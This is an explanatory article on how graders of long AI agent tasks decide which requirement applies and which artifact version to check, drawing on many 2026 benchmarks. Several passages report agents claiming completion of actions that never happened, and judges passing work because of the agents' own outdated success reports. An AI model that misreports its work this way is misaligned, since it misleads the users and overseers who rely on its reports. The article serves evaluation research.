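# Grading long AI agent tasks when the artifact keeps changing: how to decide whether the result is what was asked for

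## What does a grader have to decide when a long agent task ends?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, to reach a goal. It edits files, runs programs and sends messages, then uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours or days. Its artifacts are the things it leaves behind that someone can inspect, such as code, a document, a dataset or the contents of a database. A grader scores the result. It may be a set of tests, a comparison of database contents, a second language model or a person.

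Developers use these scores to compare agents and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behavior more likely. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* that both uses depend on a trustworthy grader.

Researchers often measure the length of a task by how long a person would need for it, not by how long the agent runs. For example, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates how long an expert takes over each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration. The agent's 50% time horizon is the duration at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found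 that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some current benchmarks use tasks at or beyond the far end of that range. The investment-banking tasks that Dücker and colleagues studied take a banker five hours on average. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 11 professional projects that originally ran for weeks to months. In these projects, 64% of the input files reach the agent only after work has begun. By the end of a project like that, the workspace holds drafts, renamed copies, corrections and notes about corrections. Each fixed state of an artifact is a version. All versions that play the same role in the work, such as the drafts of one report, form an artifact family.

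### The outcome and the agent's report of it

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt, which is the full record including everything the agent wrote, from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

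*MCAIR* (2026) formalizes the distinction with two yes-or-no judgments. The first is whether the agent's actions support the conclusion that it completed the task as required, and the second is whether its final report claims completion. If both are yes, the agent succeeded and reported it. If both are no, it failed honestly. If the agent claims completion without having completed the task, it misleads the user. An agent can also finish the work without claiming so in its report.

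Failed runs often end with a false claim by the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failures on tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the final state. In 616 of them, about 36%, the agent's closing message asserted an action that had not happened. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where a simulated user can verify the state independently. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and a hand check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels. AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, doesn't require this sorting because agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field. They wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. Those runs come only from the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, so the figure is not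 a general rate.

A grader therefore has good reason to inspect the outcome instead of relying on the agent's report. The report is still useful, though, because it may be the only place where the agent identifies which of several files is the final one.

### Four kinds of grader

Executable tests run what the agent built and check how it behaves. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from Python projects, and a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and those that passed before still do. Tests can also give partial credit. The grader in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) runs inside the agent's container after the attempt, scores several subtasks between 0 and 1 from the files, outputs and test results there, and takes a weighted average.

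For tasks that change records, designers often prefer to have the grader compare what the environment contains at the end with what it should contain. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks the backend for an order because a confirmation page is weak evidence that the order exists. The result of this kind of check doesn't depend on how the agent got there or what it wrote afterwards, but someone has to specify the right final state.

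Another approach is to compare the artifact with a reference, a known good solution. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, ask agents to recover a scientific conclusion from raw tissue data and express it in a fixed vocabulary, so that a program can match it exactly. They concede that this method penalizes valid conclusions nobody anticipated. For office files, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, reused tasks whose scripts compare the agent's file with a "golden" one. The team inspected every run by hand because such scripts miss details and edge cases.

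When a program can't check the result, benchmarks use rubrics, which are lists of plain-language criteria that a model or a human marks as met or unmet. The 24 banking tasks that Dücker and colleagues graded have between 67 and 128 criteria each. Some model judges read only the transcript, some read text extracted from the files that changed, and some are agents that open the spreadsheets and trace the formulas. Human judges are the usual standard for calibrating the models, but they sometimes disagree. Two practicing bankers, working independently, agreed on 92.1% of the verdicts, and a senior reviewer decided the rest.

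Real evaluations mix these kinds. Diks and colleagues, for example, score by exact match and use rubrics only to determine how far a failed attempt got.

### Three decisions in every grade

Whatever its kind, a grader that returns a verdict has settled three things:

1. Which requirement is in force, meaning which demands apply at the moment of grading, after later instructions have replaced earlier ones.
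2. Which artifact answers that requirement, and which version of it.
3. Whether that version is good enough.

A grader has to decide which requirement applies, which artifact to check, and how good that artifact is. Only the last decision looks like grading, and designers usually settle the other two before the agent starts, by typing a file path into a test or copying an expected value from the original instruction. This rarely matters on a ten-minute task with one output file. On a long task, the path and the value can both be out of date by the time the test runs. Benchmarks with changing requests include this problem on purpose.

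Each decision can go wrong on its own, even when the request doesn't change. Anthropic's guide describes an error about the requirement in METR's task collection, where some tasks told agents to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it, so models lost credit for following the instruction. The guide also describes a failure to find the artifact, which turned up in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check one particular location, an agent can write a working script and fail because it saved the script elsewhere. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, the grader misjudged quality when it penalized an answer of 96.12 because it expected 96.124991….

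Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found similar problems when they audited difficult tasks from more than 30 benchmarks. One software task checked for identifiers and log messages that were not in its instruction. Another benchmark, on translating C programs into Rust, required every translation to match one hand-written interface, so it rejected correct, memory-safe code whose function signatures differed.

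Some recent grading designs record these decisions so that a reviewer can see and dispute them. The rubric format in *Interlock* (2026) requires each criterion to give the path of the content to inspect, the passages in the task or workspace that justify the requirement, and the method of checking, such as recomputing a value or comparing the initial and final files. Liu and colleagues likewise attach a requirement, target artifacts and evidence to each criterion. A recorded decision can still be wrong, for example if the path leads to a stale file.

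### False accepts and false rejects

A grader makes a false accept when it passes an outcome that does not meet the request, and a false reject when it fails one that does. The false accept rate among bad outcomes is α, and the false reject rate among good outcomes is β.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports how an automatic verifier judged 229 finished retail episodes, of which 137 were bad and 92 good. The verifier passed 54 of the bad episodes, so α was 54/137, or about 39%. It rejected 16 of the good ones, so β was 16/92, or about 17%. The paper's "false-pass rate" of 21% differs from α because it divides by all 229 episodes and leaves out six of the 54 passes, in which the agent never claimed to have finished.

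Papers use different names for these error rates, as well as different denominators. *TeamBench* (2026) uses "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate" as defined here. Dücker and colleagues use "over-acceptance" and "over-rejection". They treat an unmet criterion as the thing to detect, so a "false positive" in their tables is a false reject, the opposite of what many readers would assume.

Both rates refer to the request, not to whatever the grader happened to check. Suppose a grader's quality check never errs, but in a share *w* of cases, good and bad alike, the grader applies that check to the wrong version or against a superseded requirement. Then:

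- β = *w* × the chance that the misdirected check fails, given a good outcome
- α = *w* × the chance that the misdirected check passes, given a bad outcome

If the grader opens the wrong version 20% of the time (*w* = 20%) and that version always fails, the grader rejects a fifth of all good work. Improving the quality check can't help, because the check is already perfect. Validation can also miss the problem if the people who label outcomes as good or bad open the same wrong file as the grader. Their labels will then match the grader's verdicts, and the measured error will be zero.

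### An invented example: payments.csv

In an invented example, a client asks an agent to save a schedule of supplier payments as payments.csv. The agent saves a draft there that lists a payment of 9,400 to one supplier. The next day, the client says this amount should be 9,150. The agent saves the corrected schedule as payments_v2.csv, leaves the old draft at payments.csv, and reports that the schedule is up to date.

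Now let a grader compare the amount it finds with the amount it expects, and let it do so without error. The verdict still depends on which file it opens and which instruction it follows:

| Amount the grader expects | It opens payments.csv | It opens payments_v2.csv |
|---|---|---|
| 9,400, from day one | Pass | Fail |
| 9,150, from day two | Fail | Pass |

The correction is in force in the row for day two. A grader that reads only the requested path finds 9,400 and concludes that the agent failed, while one that takes the newest file finds 9,150 and concludes that the agent succeeded.

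On a literal reading of the request, the path rule gets this right. The client changed an amount but never withdrew the path, so a payment program that collects payments.csv will send the supplier 250 too much. The newest-file rule has produced a false accept. But the path rule gives this agent the same mark as one that ignored the correction altogether, so the client would learn little from the mark about what went wrong.

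The verdicts would be reversed if the client's second message had added, "Keep the first draft for our records and send the correction as a separate file." The deliverable would then be payments_v2.csv, and the path rule would reject good work. The newest-file rule would be right in this case, but it can easily fail. If the agent's last act is to export a scratch table to check the totals, the scratch table is the newest file. Reformatting the old draft makes that draft the newest, and copying the whole folder can reset every timestamp. If the agent had overwritten payments.csv with the corrected table, both rules would have given the same verdict, so testing them on tidy workspaces will not show which one is unsafe.

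Finding the right file is not always enough. In a financial due diligence project that Liu and colleagues ran, client feedback corrected a 2026 payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2, in units of 10,000 yuan. The agent recorded the new figure in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule that feeds the calculation. A grader that searched the correct workbook for 4,249.2 would find it in the note and pass a schedule that still has the old amount.

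## When is a changed artifact still the same artifact?

The two payment files in the invented example contain different amounts, yet most people would call them versions of the same schedule. "Same" has at least five senses that matter for grading. A grader relies on one of them whenever it looks for a file or compares a file with a reference, even if its designer never chose one.

### Five senses of "same"

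| Sense | Two artifacts are the same if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | they contain exactly the same sequence of bytes | Compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the bytes, for each and compare |
| Equal content | they match after normalization, which removes differences that don't matter | Normalize both, for example by sorting rows, then compare |
| Equal behavior | they have the same effects in the same situations | Run both on the same inputs, or give both to the same program |
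| Common descent | one came from the other, or both from one ancestor, by copying and editing | Follow the record of copies and edits |
| Same role | they serve the same purpose in the work | Ask which job each one is there to do |

Comparing hashes is the only one of these tests that needs no judgment. Normalization requires someone to know which differences matter. Sorting the rows, for example, is harmless for a list of suppliers but ruins a ranking. A behavior test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Nobody can tell an artifact's role from its contents alone, because the role depends on what people want it for.

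Two artifacts can easily be the same in one sense and different in others. Suppose two programmers who have never met each write a one-line launcher, `python main.py`, one for a payroll system and the other for a game. The launchers have the same content, byte for byte, but no common ancestor and different roles. They also behave differently, since each starts the main.py in its own folder.

Two artifacts can also have equal content without being the same in other ways. Suppose two clerks independently list the same ten suppliers in different orders, one for payment and one for an audit. The lists match after sorting, but a program that handles the first name on the list could pick a different supplier from each.

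Two artifacts can be related by behavior, descent or role alone. If a tester independently writes a sorting program in another language to check the one in a product, the two programs share only their behavior. If an agent copies a script that issues invoices and edits the copy until it backs up photographs instead, the two scripts are related only by descent. If a company throws out its sales forecast and commissions a new one from scratch, with different figures, the two forecasts share only their role.

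### "The same what?"

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "identical". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), things are qualitatively identical if they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical if they are one thing. A cold pan that has been heated is numerically the same pan, though its qualities have changed. The encyclopedia's *Identity* entry also allows degrees of qualitative identity, so two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane.

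Plutarch's *Theseus* (translated 1914) contains the best-known puzzle about change. The Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing old timbers with new ones, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In a harder variant, someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks. There is a case for calling either ship the original, but they can't both be numerically identical with it, because then they would be identical with each other, and there are two of them.

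The philosopher Peter Geach held that the question is incomplete until someone answers "the same what?" Some who agree say that the repaired vessel is the same ship as the original, while the reassembled one is the same collection of planks. Critics object that this view breaks Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x is y, everything true of x is true of y. The view also doesn't help when an amoeba divides, because both halves have an equal claim to be the same amoeba as before.

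A grader can leave that dispute open and rely on a more modest claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* explains that counting makes sense only when we specify what kind of thing we are counting. Frege's example was a pack of cards, which is one deck or fifty-two cards. Similarly, a workspace may contain forty files, nine versions and one report, so "Is this the same file?" and "Is this the same report?" can have different answers without contradiction.

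### How libraries and the web describe versions

Librarians have worked out detailed rules for this. IFLA, the international federation of library associations, separates four levels in its *Library Reference Model* (2024):

- A work is a distinct intellectual or artistic creation, such as Homer's *Odyssey*.
- An expression is a particular set of words or other signs that realizes it, such as Robert Fagles's English translation.
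- A manifestation covers all copies with the same content and production plan, such as the 1997 Penguin edition of that translation.
- An item is usually a single copy, such as the second one in the Library of Congress.

Applied loosely to a workspace, "expression" means the wording of one version, "manifestation" means that wording in a particular format such as PDF, and "item" means one stored copy.

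Under IFLA's rules, correcting the spelling of a text can leave it the same expression. Revising the text creates a new expression of the same work, and a rewriting or a summary usually counts as a new work. Two introductions to calculus are different works if their authors wrote them independently, however similar they are. Ultimately, expressions belong to the same work if most users would consider them intellectually equivalent for most general purposes.

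These rules don't quite fit deliverables. If a client rejects a report and the agent starts again from scratch, a librarian may see two works, but the client is still waiting for one report. The Dublin Core Metadata Initiative, which maintains standards for describing resources, has loosened the scheme for use outside libraries. Its *OpenWEMI* keeps the four levels but lets something belong to more than one of them at once.

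*PROV-DM* (2013) is a World Wide Web Consortium standard vocabulary for provenance, the record of how something was made. It describes versions mainly by how they came about, and uses two drafts of the standard itself as an example. The December 2011 draft is a revision of the October one, which implies that it keeps substantial content from the earlier draft. The drafts are also alternates, meaning that they present aspects of the same thing, and each is a specialization, or more specific form, of the document's general web page.

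These relations are easy to overinterpret. Calling two things alternates doesn't imply that one replaced the other, since the desktop and mobile pages of one news story are alternates too. Using something while making a result also doesn't make the result a derivation of it. A painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and an agent that opened last year's report before writing a new one hasn't necessarily revised the old one. W3C leaves it to others to establish when a derivation has taken place.

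McCusker, a contributor to the W3C standard, reported in a 2012 message that 14 of 18 relations from an earlier library model map to the standard's derivation, alternate or specialization relations. But none of those relations shows a grader which version the client relies on now. For example, a revision may be a proposal the client turned down.

### Recording which version is current

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, propose a data model for agent work that adds this information. Each record describes one artifact instance, such as version 1 of a set of decision criteria, and includes these fields:

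- The family groups revisions of the same conceptual object.
- The role is what the artifact is for. Two files in the same format can have different roles, such as evidence table and plan.
- The scope is the project, customer or scenario within which a version counts as current.
- The status is active, superseded or historical, or marks the artifact as one of several active branches.

The record also lists the earlier artifacts used to make this one. In Rosen and Rosen's example, an agent system has written a memo on expanding telehealth when a new constraint requires the first year to be budget-neutral. The system writes version 2 of the decision criteria and marks version 1 as superseded. It then rebuilds the implementation plan, the recommendation and the memo, which all depend on the criteria, and leaves the evidence unchanged.

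A new artifact doesn't always replace an old one. An extra research note, for example, leaves the earlier notes valid. One artifact supersedes another only within the same role and scope, so a report written from scratch can supersede a draft even if they share no text. Some roles, such as alternative scenarios, allow several active artifacts. If a role allows only one but two are marked active, Rosen and Rosen want the system to report a conflict. That would be a sensible rule for a grader too, and safer than silently using the newest file.

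They also suggest ways to score how a system handles versions. One measure is the share of single-version roles for which the system picks the right active artifact. Another uses precision and recall to compare the artifacts it rewrote with those that needed rewriting. In the telehealth case, the criteria, plan, recommendation and memo needed rewriting. A system that rewrote those four and the claim table would have a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/4. One that rewrote only the criteria and the memo would have a precision of 2/2 but a recall of 2/4, even if the memo looked fine.

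Rosen and Rosen propose this but ran no experiment on it. They acknowledge that a system can leave an old version active by mistake, and that a well-documented artifact can still be wrong. A grader also has to know who fills in the status field, because if the agent does, the grader is again relying on the agent's own report. In the payments example, even a correct status would lead the grader to payments_v2.csv, which the client's payment program never opens.

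### Hard cases

A renamed file keeps its bytes, content and descent. Similarly, the same English text of an Agatha Christie novel was published in Britain as *They Do It with Mirrors* and in the United States as *Murder with Mirrors*. A new name rarely changes an artifact's role for a human reader, but renaming a file can break the work if another program looks for the old name.

A complete rewrite at the same path keeps the file's name and usually its role, but changes the bytes, the content and perhaps the behavior. Under W3C's definition, it is a revision only if substantial content survives. A grader that identifies artifacts by path will treat the old and new versions as the same artifact, which is correct if the client wanted a better report but misleading if the client wanted a small correction to the existing one.

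Suppose an agent splits a long report into a main text and an annex. Both come from the original, but neither does its whole job. A grader that looks for a single successor will open only one of them and may reject it as incomplete. The grader should treat the pair as the deliverable, much as IFLA treats a book rebound into several volumes as a copy of the same edition. If the agent instead makes one report for the board and another for the engineers, the two have separate roles, and the grader should check each against its own requirements.

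Two programs can behave identically without sharing a line of code. If the request was for a program that does a certain job, it doesn't matter that the code differs, though tests can only partly establish that the behavior is the same. If the request was to repair an existing program, a replacement that behaves the same as a repaired version may still be unwelcome, because the people who maintain the old code would have to learn the new code.

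An exact copy of someone else's answer matches it in bytes and content, and may do everything the client needs. It differs from an independently produced answer in its origin. W3C calls such copying quotation, which covers repeating all or part of something, whoever wrote the original. A client who only needs a working formula may not care where it came from, but the origin matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can derive the formula. The evaluator can't find that out by comparing the file with the reference.

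### Creating, editing and maintaining

Which sense should a grader use? It depends on what the client asked the agent to do.

When the task is to create something new, the artifact's role matters most. There is no earlier version to preserve, so the grader has to find whatever the agent produced for the requested purpose and judge it against the requirements. A reference can help, but the result has to resemble it only as far as the request requires. For example, it is reasonable to require identical bytes for a file that a machine must read in one exact format, but not for a market analysis. The artifact's descent matters mainly when the client wants original work or when the score is meant to measure the agent's own ability.

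An editing request refers to an existing artifact. If a lawyer asks an agent to correct one date in a contract, a newly drafted contract with the right date is a failure, even if it's a good contract. The grader can use the artifact's history to find the earlier version, and should then compare the content of the two. The requested part should have changed and, after normalization, the rest should be the same. If the lawyer also wants tracked changes or comments preserved, the grader has to check those separately, since normalization may remove them.

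For maintenance tasks, whether an artifact is still the same depends on both its role and its behavior. A program's code may change beyond recognition over the years, but its users should still be able to depend on it, and the functions that nobody asked to change should still work. SWE-bench Verified applies this rule to bug fixes. Likewise, the current edition of a monthly report should be where its readers expect it, and its definitions should not change without notice.

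The task designer can make role less vague for an automatic grader by writing down in advance what each deliverable is for, who will use it and whether more than one version may be active. Paths and hashes give the same answer every time, but that is little use if the grader opens the wrong draft every time.

### Whole files or parts of files

A grader who has chosen a sense of "the same" still needs to know whether to apply it to the whole artifact or to one part. The due diligence workbook, for instance, held both the corrected payment and the old one.

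Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, ran into this problem while testing a memory for coding agents. When an agent verifies that some behavior of a program is correct, the memory stores a hash of the specific values and logic behind it, which are identified individually rather than by file. In their example, the base rate and the VIP rate are two entries in one table in rates.py. If only the VIP rate changes, the file's hash changes too, but what the agent verified about the base rate still holds.

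The experiment used generated software projects with 96 behaviors each. The agent maintained a program that matched a reference it could read but not run. The agent then received an updated reference without version history and had to label each behavior as unaffected, affected or unprovable. A behavior was unprovable if a value had changed but the update omitted the new one.

The first version of the prompt asked which behaviors were affected by "something they depend on". About 88 of the 96 behaviors were affected if that means a file, but only about 17 if it means the values and logic that a behavior uses. The agents answered almost perfectly about files, but the scorer graded them on values and logic.

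A rough calculation shows how much that lowers the score. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged behaviors that are on the scorer's list) with recall (the share of the list that the agent flagged). An agent that flags 88 behaviors, including all 17 on the list, has a precision of 17/88 and a recall of 17/17. Its F1 is 2 × 17 / (88 + 17), or about 0.32, even though every answer was right for the question as the agent understood it.

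Hsu and colleagues then told the agents to judge each behavior by the values and logic it uses, not by the files that contain them. With the same memory, tools and model, the median score of agents with the memory rose from 0.67 to 1.000. The projects were artificial, and the comparison was between two versions of the protocol rather than a controlled test of the wording. The main rounds, which all used the clearer prompt, provide more direct evidence. Two sessions in those rounds still answered at the file level, and they scored above 0.95 against a file-level key but only 0.270 and 0.286 against the finer key.

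Conversely, 13 of the 14 sessions with the memory were perfect by the finer standard, but all 14 scored between 0.087 and 0.333 against the file-level key. A request for the files that a change affects therefore needs a different answer key from a request for the figures it affects, even in the same workspace.

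## Which request should the artifact be checked against when the request has changed?

A grader has to follow the client's whole sequence of messages to find the requirements in force, because over days of work a client may add demands, correct some, withdraw others and approve parts of the result. The original instruction doesn't include the corrections, and a grader that uses only the latest message will miss everything the client asked for earlier and still wants.

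### How later messages change earlier ones

In the simplest model, a request is a set of separate demands. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, call this set G and let the client edit it in three ways:

- Adding a demand g turns G into G ∪ {g}.
- Deleting g turns G into G \ {g}.
- Replacing g with g′ turns G into (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

The grader then checks the result against the requirements that remain after the last change to the request. In the invented payments example, the correction replaces the amount, but a file called payments.csv is still required.

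Some messages only add to a request, so the old checks remain valid. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), which deals with database queries built up in conversation, has a formal test for identifying such messages. Let S_pre be the client's commitments before a message and S_post the commitments after it. If S_pre ⊈ S_post, the client has withdrawn or replaced at least one commitment, and the grader has to retire a check. The payment correction meets this condition because the old amount is not in S_post. If the client had only asked for an extra column of due dates, the grader would add a check and keep the others.

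Sometimes the demands that apply depend on what the agent finds. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a daytime flight but will accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra. The grader has to look up the prices in the record of the run to know which demand applies.

A client's choice can create a requirement in the same way. If the brief is to propose three package designs and then extend the chosen one to the whole product range, the agent has to do the extension only after the client has chosen. An approval instead protects existing work. Once the client approves the front page, later edits should leave it unchanged, and a grader can check this only if someone kept a copy of the approved version.

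Finally, a client may add a demand that no artifact can meet by referring to something that doesn't exist, such as "the second version of the box" when there was only one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) treats such false premises as one of four kinds of miscommunication, along with faults in the intention, the parameters and the wording.

### The whole brief or the latest message?

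Benchmarks differ in how much weight they give the newest message. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes 152 interactive tasks in desktop software, where a simulated user sends follow-up messages while the agent works or after it reports that it has finished. Each new message becomes the active instruction. The score depends only on the final state of the desktop, so the task designer has to decide in advance which effects of the earlier messages should remain.

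*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative rule instead. Its 61 programming tasks have two to eight stages, and at every stage the grader checks everything the user has requested so far, as well as the functions that worked before the task began. Across 12 models, agents got newly disclosed behavior right on the first response in 77.3% of cases. But 11.4% of the requirements that had passed an earlier check failed a later one, and a grader that tested only the latest request would miss those failures.

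Feng and colleagues also separate new requests from complaints. In one task, a user of a drawing program asks for connectors that reroute when someone drags a shape. If the user later reports that a connector has stayed in its old position, that is a complaint, because the original request already covered the behavior. The distinction affects who is responsible for the extra round of work. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed their checks and received corrective feedback of this kind became fully correct within two revisions. Even when an agent fixed the individual requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

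How agents receive the requirements also affects the score, even when the final requirements and checks are the same. Agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got the full specification at the start, 51.6% when the requests arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. Scores from these three arrangements are therefore not comparable.

The cumulative rule works for these programming tasks because the users in them never withdraw a demand. Real clients do, and then a grader that still enforces every old demand will reject good work. To study this, Zhang and colleagues built IntentFlux, a benchmark in which some demands are decoys that the user later withdraws. They sensibly kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. Suppose a client asks for a list sorted by date and then drops the demand. If the grader sorts both lists before comparing them,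 an agent that still sorts by date gets the same verdict as one that doesn't, so the test can't show whether the agent followed the change.

The eight models in IntentFlux earned full credit on 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message. When they had to recover the same request from a long conversation with many revisions, they earned it on 18% to 26%. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for an equally long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 for the conversation with revisions.

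This problem can be hidden if the user restates the full request at the end. In tasks where the agent acted through live tools, the average score was 0.103 lower after a changing conversation than after a direct request, but the gap disappeared when the simulated user ended with a full restatement. Restating the request is good practice for clients, but a benchmark that includes a restatement no longer tests whether the agent can work out which requirements still apply.

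### An audit of design work

*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested agents on graphic design, where choices, approvals and revisions are routine. It used 35 briefs for work such as packaging, brand identity and online shops. Some briefs came in more than one version, with different amounts of background material, which made 43 conditions. Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted every condition. The longer assignments included one to three rounds of client feedback, which followed a script regardless of what the agent had produced.

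For each requirement, the audit asks four questions:

1. Is the requirement active? The reviewer works through the client's choices, approvals and replaced requests, checks for unmet prerequisites, and gives a reason for excluding any requirement.
2. Which artifact is relevant? An older draft, or a diagnostic image the agent made for itself, doesn't automatically count as the deliverable.
3. What changed, and what did the agent preserve? The reviewer considers the requested edit together with the protected content, the completeness of the set and the file structure.
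4. What supports the decision? The reviewer keeps facts about the files apart from the agent's assertions, the judgments of a model and acceptance by an expert.

There are three kinds of evidence. Structural evidence shows whether the right number of files exist, whether they open, and whether they have the right dimensions, format and version. Semantic evidence shows whether the agent made the requested change and left protected parts alone. Semantic evidence requires judgment, because unchanged pixels may mean that the agent preserved an approved image or that it never made the edit. Workflow evidence shows whether the agent presented its output as final, as work in progress, or as waiting for the client.

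Every scored run in the core set of 32 conditions received full structural credit. But semantic checks flagged at least one violation in 11 of Astra's runs and 5 of Claude's on the 28 core conditions that both systems completed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these flags and no expert has confirmed them, so they aren't failure rates. They also aren't independent, since five of Astra's 11 flags come from only two briefs, each run with different background material. The flags don't show which model is better at design, because Astra could generate images, while Claude had to draw with code and ran out of time on eight of the 43 conditions, four of them in the core set.

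The judge also did not see the agents' closing messages. It saw the request, the feedback, a selection of output images and facts about the files. In one assignment, neither system exported the revised visual that the client had requested, and in another, neither moved a logo whose new position was already occupied. Both systems explained the problem each time and asked the client to decide, but the judge flagged all four runs. Pan and Wang found the explanations only when they read the messages themselves, and they do not settle whether the agents were right to stop.

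### Two products or five?

In the packaging assignment, PSF-001, the agent had to propose strategies and, once the client chose one, produce packaging for five products. In its feedback, the client chose strategy 2 and asked for a different shade of lime. Astra changed the color on a sample showing two products. Claude delivered five separate images and a picture of the whole range.

The brief required the agents to make all five once the client had chosen. But the test program also told them to apply only the change requested in each round, which supports the narrower reading. The judge flagged Astra's run but not Claude's, and Pan and Wang don't decide which delivery answered the request.

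One way to reconcile the two instructions is to ask when the agent must satisfy each one. The revised sample may be an adequate response to the feedback. But if the agent submits it as the finished job, three products are missing, because the feedback didn't cancel the request for them.

An assignment for an online shop, ECO-001, had the same structure but a different result. The agent had to deliver six launch images once the client had selected a direction. Both systems received the same feedback, which explicitly selected the urban-commute direction and requested quieter styling. Astra revised a board showing the direction, and the judge marked the six-image requirement as not applicable because the selection was supposedly still pending. Claude exported six images but labeled one provisional, because the product photo it had been given didn't show the hanging loop that image was supposed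 to depict. The judge marked Claude's set as a violation.

So the system that delivered six images failed the check, and the system that delivered none of the six escaped it. The judge was mistaken about which requirement applied, or at least inconsistent, since one message can't both make and not make a selection. Assessing the images more accurately wouldn't have helped. The judge needed to decide once, before looking at either system's output, whether the feedback had activated the larger set.

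### Feedback on a version that doesn't exist

The brand identity assignment, BID-001, included feedback that neither system could follow as written. The client wanted to keep version 2 of a gift box and a marketplace image, and to restore the empty space around a standee (a freestanding store display) to how it was in version 1. But both systems' latest designs were version 1, and their version 3 folders contained only records and diagnostic material. Astra asked for the missing standee files, and Claude asked which store display the client meant and explained how it had interpreted the version numbers.

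A grader that looks for a preserved version 2 will find nothing and may conclude that the agent lost approved work. It should first find out why the version is missing. If the agent failed to produce version 2 when the client requested it, that failure belongs to the earlier round. If the client never had a version 2, the agent had nothing to preserve.

The choice of request can change how systems compare. In a small pilot, Pan and Wang had a model regrade earlier work by Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under rules that separated missing prerequisites from the quality of the revision. On BID-001, Sol originally scored 64 to 94 and Astra 40 to 70. Under the revised rules, both scored 60 to 100. The ranges are wide because some parts of the score couldn't be observed. The files hadn't changed, so Sol's apparent lead depended on how the grader treated the missing version.

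The pilot doesn't show that the new rules are correct. It covered only seven pairs of outputs, and no expert has reviewed the results. On another task, the judge gave Sol's unchanged output 59.1 when it saw the two systems' work in one order and 89.1 when it saw them in the opposite order. Clear rules about the request can remove one source of error, but they don't make the judge's scores stable.

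### When old evidence outlives the files

After a request changes, the workspace may still contain a report from the agent confirming that an earlier version of the artifact met the requirements. A grader that accepts this report as evidence about the current version can pass work that is outdated or missing.

Pan and Wang describe earlier tests of this problem. In one, the testers deleted the image files the agent had delivered for an advertising campaign. In another, they replaced an edited preview with the unedited original. Both times, they left the agent's own evidence of success in place, and the judge still gave 5 out of 5.

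A replacement judge, which excluded the agent's reports and received independently collected facts about the files, gave 0 out of 5 for the deleted images and 1 out of 5 for the unedited preview. The original judge had wrongly accepted results that a simple check for the files would have caught. The testers ran few tests and discarded the original judge's raw scores, so we can't tell how common this error is. They also left all of the agent's evidence in place, so we don't know which part of it misled the judge.

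A judge that ignores the agent's reports can still make the opposite error. In another archived case, a judge described an image as unchanged, although a comparison found that 69,746 of its 1,069,056 pixels (about 6.5%) had changed. That doesn't prove the edit was good, but the judge's stated reason was false, and a program could have checked it.

### At a checkpoint or at handover

An artifact can meet the requirements one day and fail them the next without changing, as the first payment schedule did. Grading at a checkpoint measures whether the agent met the requirements that applied at that point, given what it knew, while grading at handover measures whether the files the client finally receives meet the requirements that apply then. To grade a checkpoint fairly, the grader needs saved copies of the submission and the request from that day.

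An agent can also react properly to a revision and still end up not meeting it. For the DynaRev tasks, Zhang and colleagues had a model judge whether each agent adjusted its behavior right after a revision. The five agents did so about two-thirds of the time. By the end, GPT-6.1 Sol had met an average of 58.7% of the revised requirements when it reacted appropriately and 46.5% when it did not, the largest difference among the five. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the averages differed only slightly, at 72.0% and 69.6%. Checking an agent's reaction right after a revision is therefore a poor substitute for checking the final result.

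DeliverBench, by Liu and colleagues, grades at both points. It contains 11 professional projects from fields such as finance, law, medicine and interior design, with 150 subtasks in total. An agent works through each project in a single workspace, and later subtasks build on its own earlier files. Nobody replaces a bad file with a correct one, so an early mistake can spread, though the agent can go back and fix it.

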